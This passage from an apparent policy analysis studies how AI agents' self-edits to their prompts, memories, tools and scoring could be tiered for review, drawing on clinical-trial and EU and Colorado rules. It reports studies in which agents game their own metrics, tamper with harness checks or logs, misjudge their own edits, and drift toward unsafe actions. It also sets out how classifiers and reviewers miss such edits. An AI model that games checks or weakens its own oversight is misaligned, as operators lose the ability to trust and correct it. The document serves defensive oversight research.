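The list and the two criteria differ most clearly on the rule about asking and the note about flaky tests. The list treats both as wording, although the rule works like a permission and the note works like a change to the test settings. Adding entries to the list would help only partly, because an entry for any text that mentions skipping tests would miss a note that "the checkout suite wastes time on Fridays", which could also lead the AI to skip tests.

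Microsoft publishes a working example of such a list for changes that coding agents make to software. Spelling corrections, log messages and formatting are low impact, and the agent makes these changes directly. A new function is medium impact, so the agent presents a plan and waits for the developer to confirm it. A new service or a change to a public interface requires explicit approval, a full review and a written record of the design decision. If a task classified as low impact turns out to be more complex, the agent must pause and reclassify it as medium.

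This list is for software in general and would need changes before it could sort self-edits. Rewording a log message is harmless in most programs, but an agent's log may be the main evidence of what the agent did.

A list by type also lets people choose the type that gets less scrutiny. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company using a high-risk AI system in the EU might guide it with text prompts instead of fine-tuning (further training of the model). Even if both had the same effect, the company could argue that prompts did not modify the system enough to give the company the legal duties of a provider. An agent could also come to favor the less scrutinized type without planning to evade review. If notes took effect at once and tool changes waited for days, a process that kept whatever improved the score soonest would accumulate many notes.

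Lists are still useful because software can apply them instantly and consistently. The best approach is probably to combine them with general criteria, as the EU does with its examples for trials. A list would work well for edits to tools, enforced permissions, logging and scoring, where the type of edit is easy to verify. The general criteria would work better for edits to instructions and memories, where the risk depends on what the text means.

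### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has its own definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23), which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes and analyses. A change made after a system is on the market or in use is substantial if it meets two conditions. The first is that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The second is that the change either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. The provider then needs a new assessment, as if it had built a new system.

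Unlike the trial definition, this one has no word like "likely" and sets no minimum size for the effect on compliance. It also exempts changes the provider planned, whereas the trial definition has no such exemption and leaves planned changes to separate guidance.

The AI Act's requirements include record-keeping and human oversight, so they partly overlap with the two criteria. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to transparency and oversight among those that can matter for compliance. If the coding agent were a high-risk system, dropping arguments from its logs or loosening the rule on when to ask could be a substantial modification. Systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but an agent that maintains an online shop is unlikely to be. If it isn't, none of the eight edits would require a new assessment.

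Even for those systems, small changes are hard to classify. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for junior jobs. If the retailer also used it to judge existing staff for promotion, fed it attendance records and added video analysis, that would probably be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowered the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's settings, because the system's risks might change even though its code and training data would not. Raising an agent's retry limit is hard to classify for the same reason.

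The exemption for planned changes matters most for agents that keep learning. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, if the assessment did not foresee and test continuous learning, any resulting change in behaviour might be a substantial modification. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, as does a sponsor writing its first protocol. For example, "the agent may improve its instructions" would cover nearly any change, so an assessor would learn almost nothing from it.

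General-purpose AI systems such as chat assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment, so the comparison has no baseline. Schnurr considers a provider that adds planning and tools to such an assistant. Once connected to a company's systems, the assistant might start doing work that counts as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, although nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr finds the current rules poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

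There is no enforcement record to help with these questions. According to *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

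### Colorado's two triggers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes a lighter approach. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

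The law defines two kinds of change. An "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is for, including its documented, advertised or contracted use. A "material update" is a new version or revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's stated use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. Cosmetic changes, routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect.

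In either case, the developer must notify businesses using the system of the change within a reasonable time. It can do this through public release notes if it tells each business about them directly. It must keep records, including version numbers and lists of changes, for at least three years. Nobody has to approve the change first, so both kinds of change would fall in the notice tier.

The definition of a material update is closer to the two criteria, because it depends on the likely effect of an edit rather than its type. It explicitly includes default settings, so a developer that changed the standard cut-off in a hiring tool would have to consider whether the change was material. The word "deliberate" in the other definition fits self-edits badly. If an agent rewrote its own instructions overnight and began ranking applicants for a different kind of job, the developer could argue that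 it had changed nothing deliberately. That argument would be harder to make under the test for a material update, because a developer that lets an agent edit itself should reasonably expect some edits to matter.

Both duties to notify apply to developers. An agent working for an employer might save a memory that changes how it ranks that employer's applicants, without any new release from the developer. The employer must keep records that show compliance, which may include lists of changes, but the law does not clearly require notice of such an edit.

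### The UN University framework

The framework in Liu's report for the United Nations University deals directly with harnesses, though its recommendations are not law. Liu divides an agent into eight layers, from the model at the bottom to the user's interface at the top. The layers between cover access to models, the information the model receives, tools, permissions, the control loop and saved sessions. Under the framework, organisations would approve the harness configuration separately from both the model and the finished application.

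Liu also recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk, but judges risk by deployment rather than by edit. An internal assistant that can only read documents needs less assurance than one that writes to databases or sends messages. The relevant factors include the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, the scope of its tools and whether people can reverse its actions. Liu does recommend that the person responsible for a subject area should review changes to the agent's skill files in that area, but does not sort edits into tiers.

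An operator could sort both deployments and edits. A retry limit of 30 might need only a notice in the read-only assistant but approval in an agent that updates medical records. The operator could record the deployment's risk level in the baseline and use it to set the conditions on the fast-check list.

The eight layers would make a useful checklist for the baseline, but an edit's layer is a poor guide to its risk. "Ask before deleting files" can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, which belongs to the information layer, or a rule that the software enforces, which belongs to the permissions layer. Weakening either could lead the agent to delete the same files.

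### Small edits with large effects

Someone could object that sorting edits in advance won't work. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reviews evidence that models react strongly to minor changes in phrasing or structure, even when the meaning stays the same. If so, a corrected spelling mistake might matter more than a new tool, and the record-only tier would be unsafe.

A small edit to a trial protocol can also have a large effect, as when moving a decimal point turns a dose of 1.0 mg into 10 mg. But a doctor who reads the protocol can see why that edit matters, and would ignore a misplaced comma. In a prompt, a misplaced comma may change how a model behaves. A reviewer who compares two prompts line by line can judge how the meaning changed, but may miss what changes the behaviour.

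Memory can have similar effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which giving negative memories higher importance scores measurably changed how agents behaved over time. Small changes to the agents' personality descriptions also had large and sometimes unpredictable effects. Such effects may not be apparent from the code.

Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in those with supervised fine-tuning, and when the prompt included worked examples. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still react to phrasing, the structure of the conversation, the requested format and the available tools.

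This evidence is a serious problem for a list that assumes wording changes are harmless. It is weaker evidence against sorting edits at all, because a model that answers reworded questions differently isn't necessarily more dangerous. The type of edit also limits the possible damage. An oddly worded prompt can make an agent misuse the tools it has, but it can't by itself give the agent a password that the harness withholds.

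Some evidence suggests that the type of edit also matters for performance. Liu cites an experiment in which ten rounds of automatic harness edits raised the pass rate on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. When the researchers tested the components separately, most of the gain came from tools, control software and long-term memory, with less from the prompt. The experiment covered only one system and one set of tasks, and it did not measure safety.

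Adding behavioural tests would answer the objection better. Before a text edit takes effect, the operator could run the old and new versions of the agent in the same risky situations and count how often each asks before deleting a file, skips a test or tries to leave its permitted folder. If the difference exceeded a set limit, the edit would move up a tier. A good result would not move an edit down, because an agent with a new network tool could pass every test and the tool could still give an attacker access.

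These tests would have to run the agent itself, with its tools and memory. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions about what it would do are a poor guide to what an agent does. An agent receives different information than a model answering a questionnaire does, has many more possible actions and works over many steps. A model might say that it would ask before deleting a file, then delete one without asking in the middle of a long task.

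Behavioural tests are good at finding common failures but often miss rare ones. If an edited agent failed to ask in 10% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 runs would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If it failed once in 1,000 cases, that chance would be 94%. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. An operator might do this for a new payment tool, but is unlikely to do it for every note about a package manager.

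Passing the tests would also prove little about situations the tests didn't cover. Qin and colleagues found that subtle changes to a prompt could greatly alter how a model combined the parts of its input even when its output stayed the same. Two versions of an agent might therefore behave identically in the tests and differ elsewhere. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends continuing to monitor the agent after approval and reassessing it if its behaviour moves too far from the baseline.

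Behavioural tests can't replace sorting edits by type when an edit changes the evidence the tests rely on. If an agent rewrites its scoring script or stops logging its deletions, the results may look better because the tests have become worse at finding problems. Edits to logs, tests, scores and monitors should therefore need approval even when every test passes.

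## What the trial failures predict for self-edits

Sorting edits into tiers helps only if each edit goes in the right tier. Clinical trials suggest five ways this could go wrong with agents. An agent might call its own substantial edits minor, describe them in a way that leaves out what matters, or make minor edits that add up to a substantial one. Changes to how people measure the agent might pass as administrative. If review is slow, agents and their operators might bundle edits or assign them to too low a tier.

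No one appears to have published an experiment in which agents were asked to sort their own edits by risk, so most of the evidence on these predictions is indirect.

### Agents judging their own edits

A company in one UK inspection report planned to move patients off an approved protocol and saw no need for a substantial amendment. Sponsors may make this mistake because they want to avoid delay or because they are too close to their own plans. An agent pays no fees, but the model that wrote an edit still has its reasons for the edit in its context, so it may also be too close to its plan.

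In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. They kept each action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. Models tended to rate an action as less risky, or more correct, when it appeared as something they had just done than in a fresh conversation. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. A company that tested its classifier only on others' edits could therefore overestimate how well the classifier would judge its own edits.

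Agents are also poor at foreseeing the harm their edits do. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the ten-round editing experiment that Liu cites. In each round, the editing agent, using GPT-5.4, listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. The researchers compared these lists with the next round's results.

| | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
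| Share of these tasks that the agent predicted | 51.4% | 11.1% |
| Share that random guesses would have predicted | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Share of the agent's predictions that came true | 33.7% | 11.8% |
| Share of random guesses that would have come true | 6.5% | 5.6% |

The agent was about five times better than chance at predicting benefits but only about twice as good as chance at predicting damage. Classifying an edit also requires predicting what might go wrong, although the damage here was broken tasks rather than safety failures.

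*Harness-R1* (2026) reports a related weakness in large models that edited a harness without rerunning the agent. Their edits looked reasonable but did not reliably help. A much smaller model, trained on the measured results of its edits, reached 53.6% on the same tasks, compared with 48.8% for GLM-5.2.

This evidence supports the first prediction, though none of these experiments asked a model to choose a level of review. The obvious remedy is to have a separate model classify the edit in a fresh context, without reading the proposer's arguments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach for its coding agent, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Adding these made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the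 user wanted.

The remedy requires an extra model call for each edit and removes useful context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

### Descriptions that leave out the damage

The ethics committee at San Diego State approved brain stimulation without the information it had asked for, and OHRP lists incomplete descriptions among the recurring problems with amendments. Reviewers of an agent's self-edits could also get incomplete descriptions, because the model that writes an edit usually also writes the summary they read first.

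Programmers already face this problem with pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted with a description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could produce misleading ones in large numbers.

According to figures from Lin and colleagues, the agent's lists omitted nearly nine in ten of the tasks that broke in the next round. Some of those tasks probably failed by chance, which no description could have predicted. Even so, a reviewer who relied on the lists would have had little idea what each edit might damage, despite having a good idea of its purpose.

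The evidence therefore supports the prediction for effects on performance, but it hasn't been tested for effects on safety. As one remedy, software could compare the old and new harness and list every changed file, permission and log setting, so that the reviewer sees these facts before the agent's summary. This comparison is easy to run, but it doesn't show what the change will do.

Lin and colleagues also check the agent's predictions against later results. Their system saves each edit separately and reverses those that don't work. This check requires running all 89 tasks at least twice per round, and the ten rounds took about 32 hours. It detects damage only after the edit has taken effect, and only if a task measures it.

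### Safe edits that become unsafe together

The European Commission warns that small updates can add up to a substantial change. None of the trial cases clearly shows this happening, but the evidence from AI agents is stronger.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for edits that were safe separately but unsafe together. In their banking example, an edit to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and an edit to its memory adds a bank account. An existing rule gives everyone in the group access to the account. Neither edit alone gives Bob access to anything new, but together they give him access to the account.

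In the experiments, the researchers put four published methods for improving an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools into a single harness. The agent used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and nobody planted malicious edits. For each pair of edits, the researchers ran the agent on the same request in four versions of the harness:

- the original harness
- the harness with only the first edit
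- the harness with only the second edit
- the harness with both edits

The researchers kept a pair for analysis only if the original harness was safe and each edit alone was safe and compatible with doing the task. A pair counted as a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both edits in place and the record of its actions showed that the combination caused it. They repeated this with groups of three, keeping only those in which each edit and each pair passed.

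| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench (varied tasks with safety risks) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench (ten professional roles) | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |
| Total | 43 | 18 |

The 18 groups of three are a particular problem for reviewers, because testing every edit and every pair would have found nothing wrong.

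The percentages would be a poor guide to how common such failures are in real systems, which Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate. The banking requests were 60 variants of a single request to calculate a refund, and every pair tested on them included the same new tool, so the 22 failures are closely related. Only 11 pairs were tested on Agent-SafetyBench, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

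The role of the tool also shows a weakness in sorting edits one at a time. A trial-style scheme would send a new tool for approval, and a reviewer who tested only the tool would find it safe. A month later, the AI could add a harmless-looking memory, which would only have to be recorded, so nobody would test the two together.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has n edits in each of three categories (memory, prompts and skills, and tools), the number of combinations that draw on at least two categories, with at most one edit from each, is

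3n² + n³

Ten edits in each category give 1,300 combinations, and 20 give 9,200. At that point, a single new memory adds another 440.

The researchers instead keep a map of edits that could affect the same action. When a new edit arrives, a smaller model looks for plausible interactions with related edits. If every edit in a related group becomes active during a task, a safety check runs before the agent acts. The researchers compared this method with three others.

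| Safety check | Unsafe pairs remaining, out of 43 | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 | 81 to 140 seconds |
| Retest the whole harness after an edit | 12 | 77 to 138 seconds |
| Retest only the behaviour an edit is likely to affect | 14 | 17 to 34 seconds |
| Monitor the mapped interactions | 3 | 20 to 33 seconds |

The monitor caught nearly as many failures as checking every action did, in about a quarter of the time. But its safety check used each benchmark's own definition of a violation. An operator would have to define violations for its own business, and would probably miss some of what could go wrong.

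Retesting the whole harness missed 12 unsafe pairs of edits because a test reveals an interaction only if it activates both edits. The behavioural tests suggested for text edits have the same limitation.

### How experience can make an agent less safe

Edits can also add up over weeks of ordinary use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of agents before and after the agents collected memories, built tools or reorganised their own workflows. The paper also covered models that retrained themselves, which is not a self-edit.

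In one experiment, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software faults and saving general strategies from its attempts. In another, an automated system spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of a programming agent that used Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code. They also tried simple fixes, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and adding a safety instruction to the second agent's workflow.

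| Agent | Measure | Before the edits | After the edits | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memories | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memories | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with the improved workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with the improved workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

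The improved workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, which can do more damage when the request is harmful. A reviewer could easily have approved this harmless-looking workflow as a way to improve quality.

The researchers also gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the ratings those cases had received. The models often copied whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases, or 51.4% when told to treat the records as references. Without the records, none of them did. The researchers used only 40 cases and designed them to create a conflict between earning high ratings and serving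 users or the business, so the rates would be much lower in everyday use.

Edits to tools carried similar risks. Eight models each created a tool for one task and could reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the 25 test cases ended unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures came from insecure tools, and others from agents using sound tools carelessly.

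When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and offered them as tools to six models, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them. Telling that model to assess a project's safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. The researchers also propose scanning new tools for faults and having a second model check them again before each reuse, but they did not test this.

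Safety can decline suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then deteriorated. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. A rule that triggered a review after every 100 edits would have been too late, because the memory of that one refund was already a substantial change.

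*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which accumulated edits made an agent less likely to raise its score on a programming task without achieving the intended improvement. The original agent did this in 55% of 38 held-out tests, a later version in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. An agent designed by people did it in 39%. The system had not selected edits based on this behaviour, and the researchers could not identify which edits reduced it.

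Good evidence therefore supports the prediction that small edits add up, but their combined effect is not always harmful. The most practical remedy is to rerun a fixed set of safety tests at regular intervals and compare the results with those of the approved version. Operators would have to pay for the extra runs and decide in advance how large a decline should stop the agent from editing itself further.

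### Changes to how people measure the agent

In UK trials, companies repeatedly started using new lists of expected side effects before the MHRA had approved them. These lists determine which reactions the regulator hears about quickly, although updating one can look like paperwork. An agent's scoring script and log settings have a similar role. An edit that makes the scoring easier raises the score, so a performance gate will tend to keep the edit.

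AI systems often exploit weak measurements. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that gamed its own metric without solving the underlying problem. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly rewrote code to improve the code's score. In 73.8% of attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the score rose but performance on the real task did not.

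These agents mostly exploited a flawed score rather than changing how the score works. But an agent that edits its own harness can make either problem persist. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit such edits, so the damage can compound. A faulty check in the harness produces bad results until somebody notices, rather than the single bad result that comes from cheating on one task.

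A high safety score can also come from this process. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that one version of a harness got a perfect score on the tasks used to select it, but the score was an artefact. The researchers therefore disregard their own system's security score of 93.3 on its selection tasks and rely on tasks that the editing model never sees.

This evidence supports the prediction that self-editing will corrupt measurements. No one has tested whether a classifier would mistake such edits for administrative ones. At least one developer already treats some of them as serious, since Claude Code's automatic mode has default rules against disabling logs or changing the agent's own permission settings.

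*Harmony Harness* prevents some of this damage by saving the scoring files before each edit and restoring them afterwards. Lin and colleagues similarly make the scoring program, the activity records and the model's settings read-only. These protections also stop the agent from repairing a faulty test or adding a useful log entry, so a person has to do it. Someone must also keep writing new hidden tasks, because a system that repeatedly uses the same ones to choose edits will gradually adapt to them.

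### Slow review and tired reviewers

EU sponsors have a reason to combine changes because each one waits in a queue. OHRP suspected that overwork caused many of the problems at Johns Hopkins. No trial study appears to have measured whether longer waits lead to more misclassification. For AI, the closest evidence comes from companies where people review code that agents wrote.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output using AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

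| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2× |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by software | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer left comments in about as many reviews each month as before, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra reviews by clicking "approve".

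This did not cause an obvious drop in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many faults. It would be especially weak for self-edits, because people tend to reverse a change when something visibly breaks, and a missing log entry causes no visible failure.

Public software projects show a smaller effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. The difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. People reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors who ran fleets of agents, but the rate for similar contributors was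 only about 50% before such agents were in use.

Slow or frequent approval checks can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

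The evidence on bundling is less clear. At the company studied by He et al., the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Developers may have combined changes to save reviewers' time, but AI also makes it easier to write more code. The researchers found that the extra work included proportionally more new features and bug fixes.

Slow review seems to make people review less carefully and avoid controls. No one has tested whether it makes agents bundle or under-classify their edits. The best remedy is probably to reserve human approval for a small number of edits and limit how many can wait at once. When the queue is full, the agent would have to stop proposing substantial edits, so it would improve more slowly.

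Adding an AI reviewer may not be enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, along with a wider survey. In the survey, developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, and some worried about relying on it too much.

### How often approval classifiers are wrong

Developers have published error rates for models that approve or block an agent's actions. Those actions differ from lasting edits to a harness, but the error rates give a rough idea of how well a classifier might judge such edits.

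| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier on real actions by its staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic's classifier on commands from a controlled study | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| People shown the same commands | 86% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Independent stress test of Anthropic's classifier | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

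In the controlled study, Anthropic paid professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance did not decline. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier works.

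BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the stress test, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as instructions to clean up files or restart a service. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier has trouble with such cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The 81% miss rate is therefore closer to a worst case than an average.

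The 17% rate is also based on 52 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Lasting edits may be harder to judge than individual actions, because an edit's effects can depend on tasks the agent has not yet received.

### What a random audit would find

An operator could check its classifier by having people review a random sample of the edits it labelled minor. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 self-edits a week, 20 of them substantial, and the classifier misses 10% of the substantial edits and wrongly flags 5% of the minor ones.

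- Substantial edits sent to review: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Minor edits sent to review: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- All edits sent to review: 18 + 49 = 67
- Edits labelled minor: 1,000 − 67 = 933, including 2 that are really substantial

If people audited 5% of the 933, or about 47 a week, and recognised every substantial edit they saw, they would find an average of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 escaped edits a week, or one every ten weeks. The chance of finding none in ten weeks would still be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over a year, 104 substantial edits would escape and the audit would find about five of them.

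The next table varies the miss rate and the size of the audit. The rows with a 17% miss rate use the miss and false alarm rates from Anthropic's test of real actions, and the rows with 81% use those from the stress test. The other rows keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Substantial edits missed | Escaped edits per week | Edits sent to review per week | Average weeks per find, 5% audit | Average weeks per find, 20% audit |
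|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 69 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 67 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 17% | 3.4 | 21 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 59 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 81% | 16.2 | 198 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A small audit would reveal a very bad classifier within weeks, but would take years to distinguish a good one from a fairly good one. If the auditors found nothing for a long time, that could also mean they were missing things.

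Larger audits take a lot of reviewer time. If each edit takes ten minutes to read, reviewing the 67 flagged edits and auditing 5% of the rest would take 19 hours a week. A 20% audit would bring the total to 42 hours, which is a full-time job.

Planting known substantial edits in a test copy of the system would measure the miss rate faster. If the classifier missed 10 of 100, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 18%. Someone would have to write realistic examples, and the classifier might still do worse on an agent's real edits.

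The review could be a bigger weakness than the classifier. Of the 67 edits sent to review, 49 would be false alarms, so reviewers would get used to approving edits. If they caught only 13.6% of the 18 substantial edits, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would approve about 16 of them, eight times as many as the classifier missed. Reviewers would probably do better, because people examine some proposals more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests.

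### How agents differ from trial sponsors

An agent making 1,000 edits a week would make 52,000 a year, nearly three times the number of trial amendments that the UK authority handled for England and Wales in the year to March 2020. A committee could not read them all, but the volume would make it possible to measure misclassification, which no trial regulator appears to have done.

Mistakes are more urgent for the agent than for a trial sponsor because the agent makes changes much faster. Finding an escaped edit takes ten weeks on average, and in that time the agent would make another 10,000 edits, some of which might depend on the escaped one. A sponsor would rarely make more than one or two amendments in the same period.

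An agent's changes can be easier to reverse than a trial's, because a trial sponsor can withdraw a new dose but can't undo its effects on people who have already taken it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, note that operators can roll back edits to text but cannot precisely undo changes to a model's weights. The ability to roll back edits is a good reason to let more self-edits take effect before review, as long as the agent has little access to the outside world.

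Restoring an old file may not be enough, however. An agent might save a false memory, use it to write a new skill, and then share that skill with another agent. Deleting the memory would leave both copies of the skill in place. In a survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair such inherited damage. An operator would need to record which edits led to which others, and even then could not recall any emails the agent had already sent.

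An agent might also be able to edit a classifier inside its own harness, whereas a sponsor can submit a misleading description but can't rewrite the regulator's instructions. If the proposer and the classifier use the same model, they may overlook the same dangers, even in separate conversations.

Keeping the classifier outside the harness, where the agent can't edit it, deals with the first problem. Using a different model would reduce the second, though it might be more expensive or less capable. The operator would also have to treat every update to the classifier as a substantial change, because a small error in it would affect every later edit.
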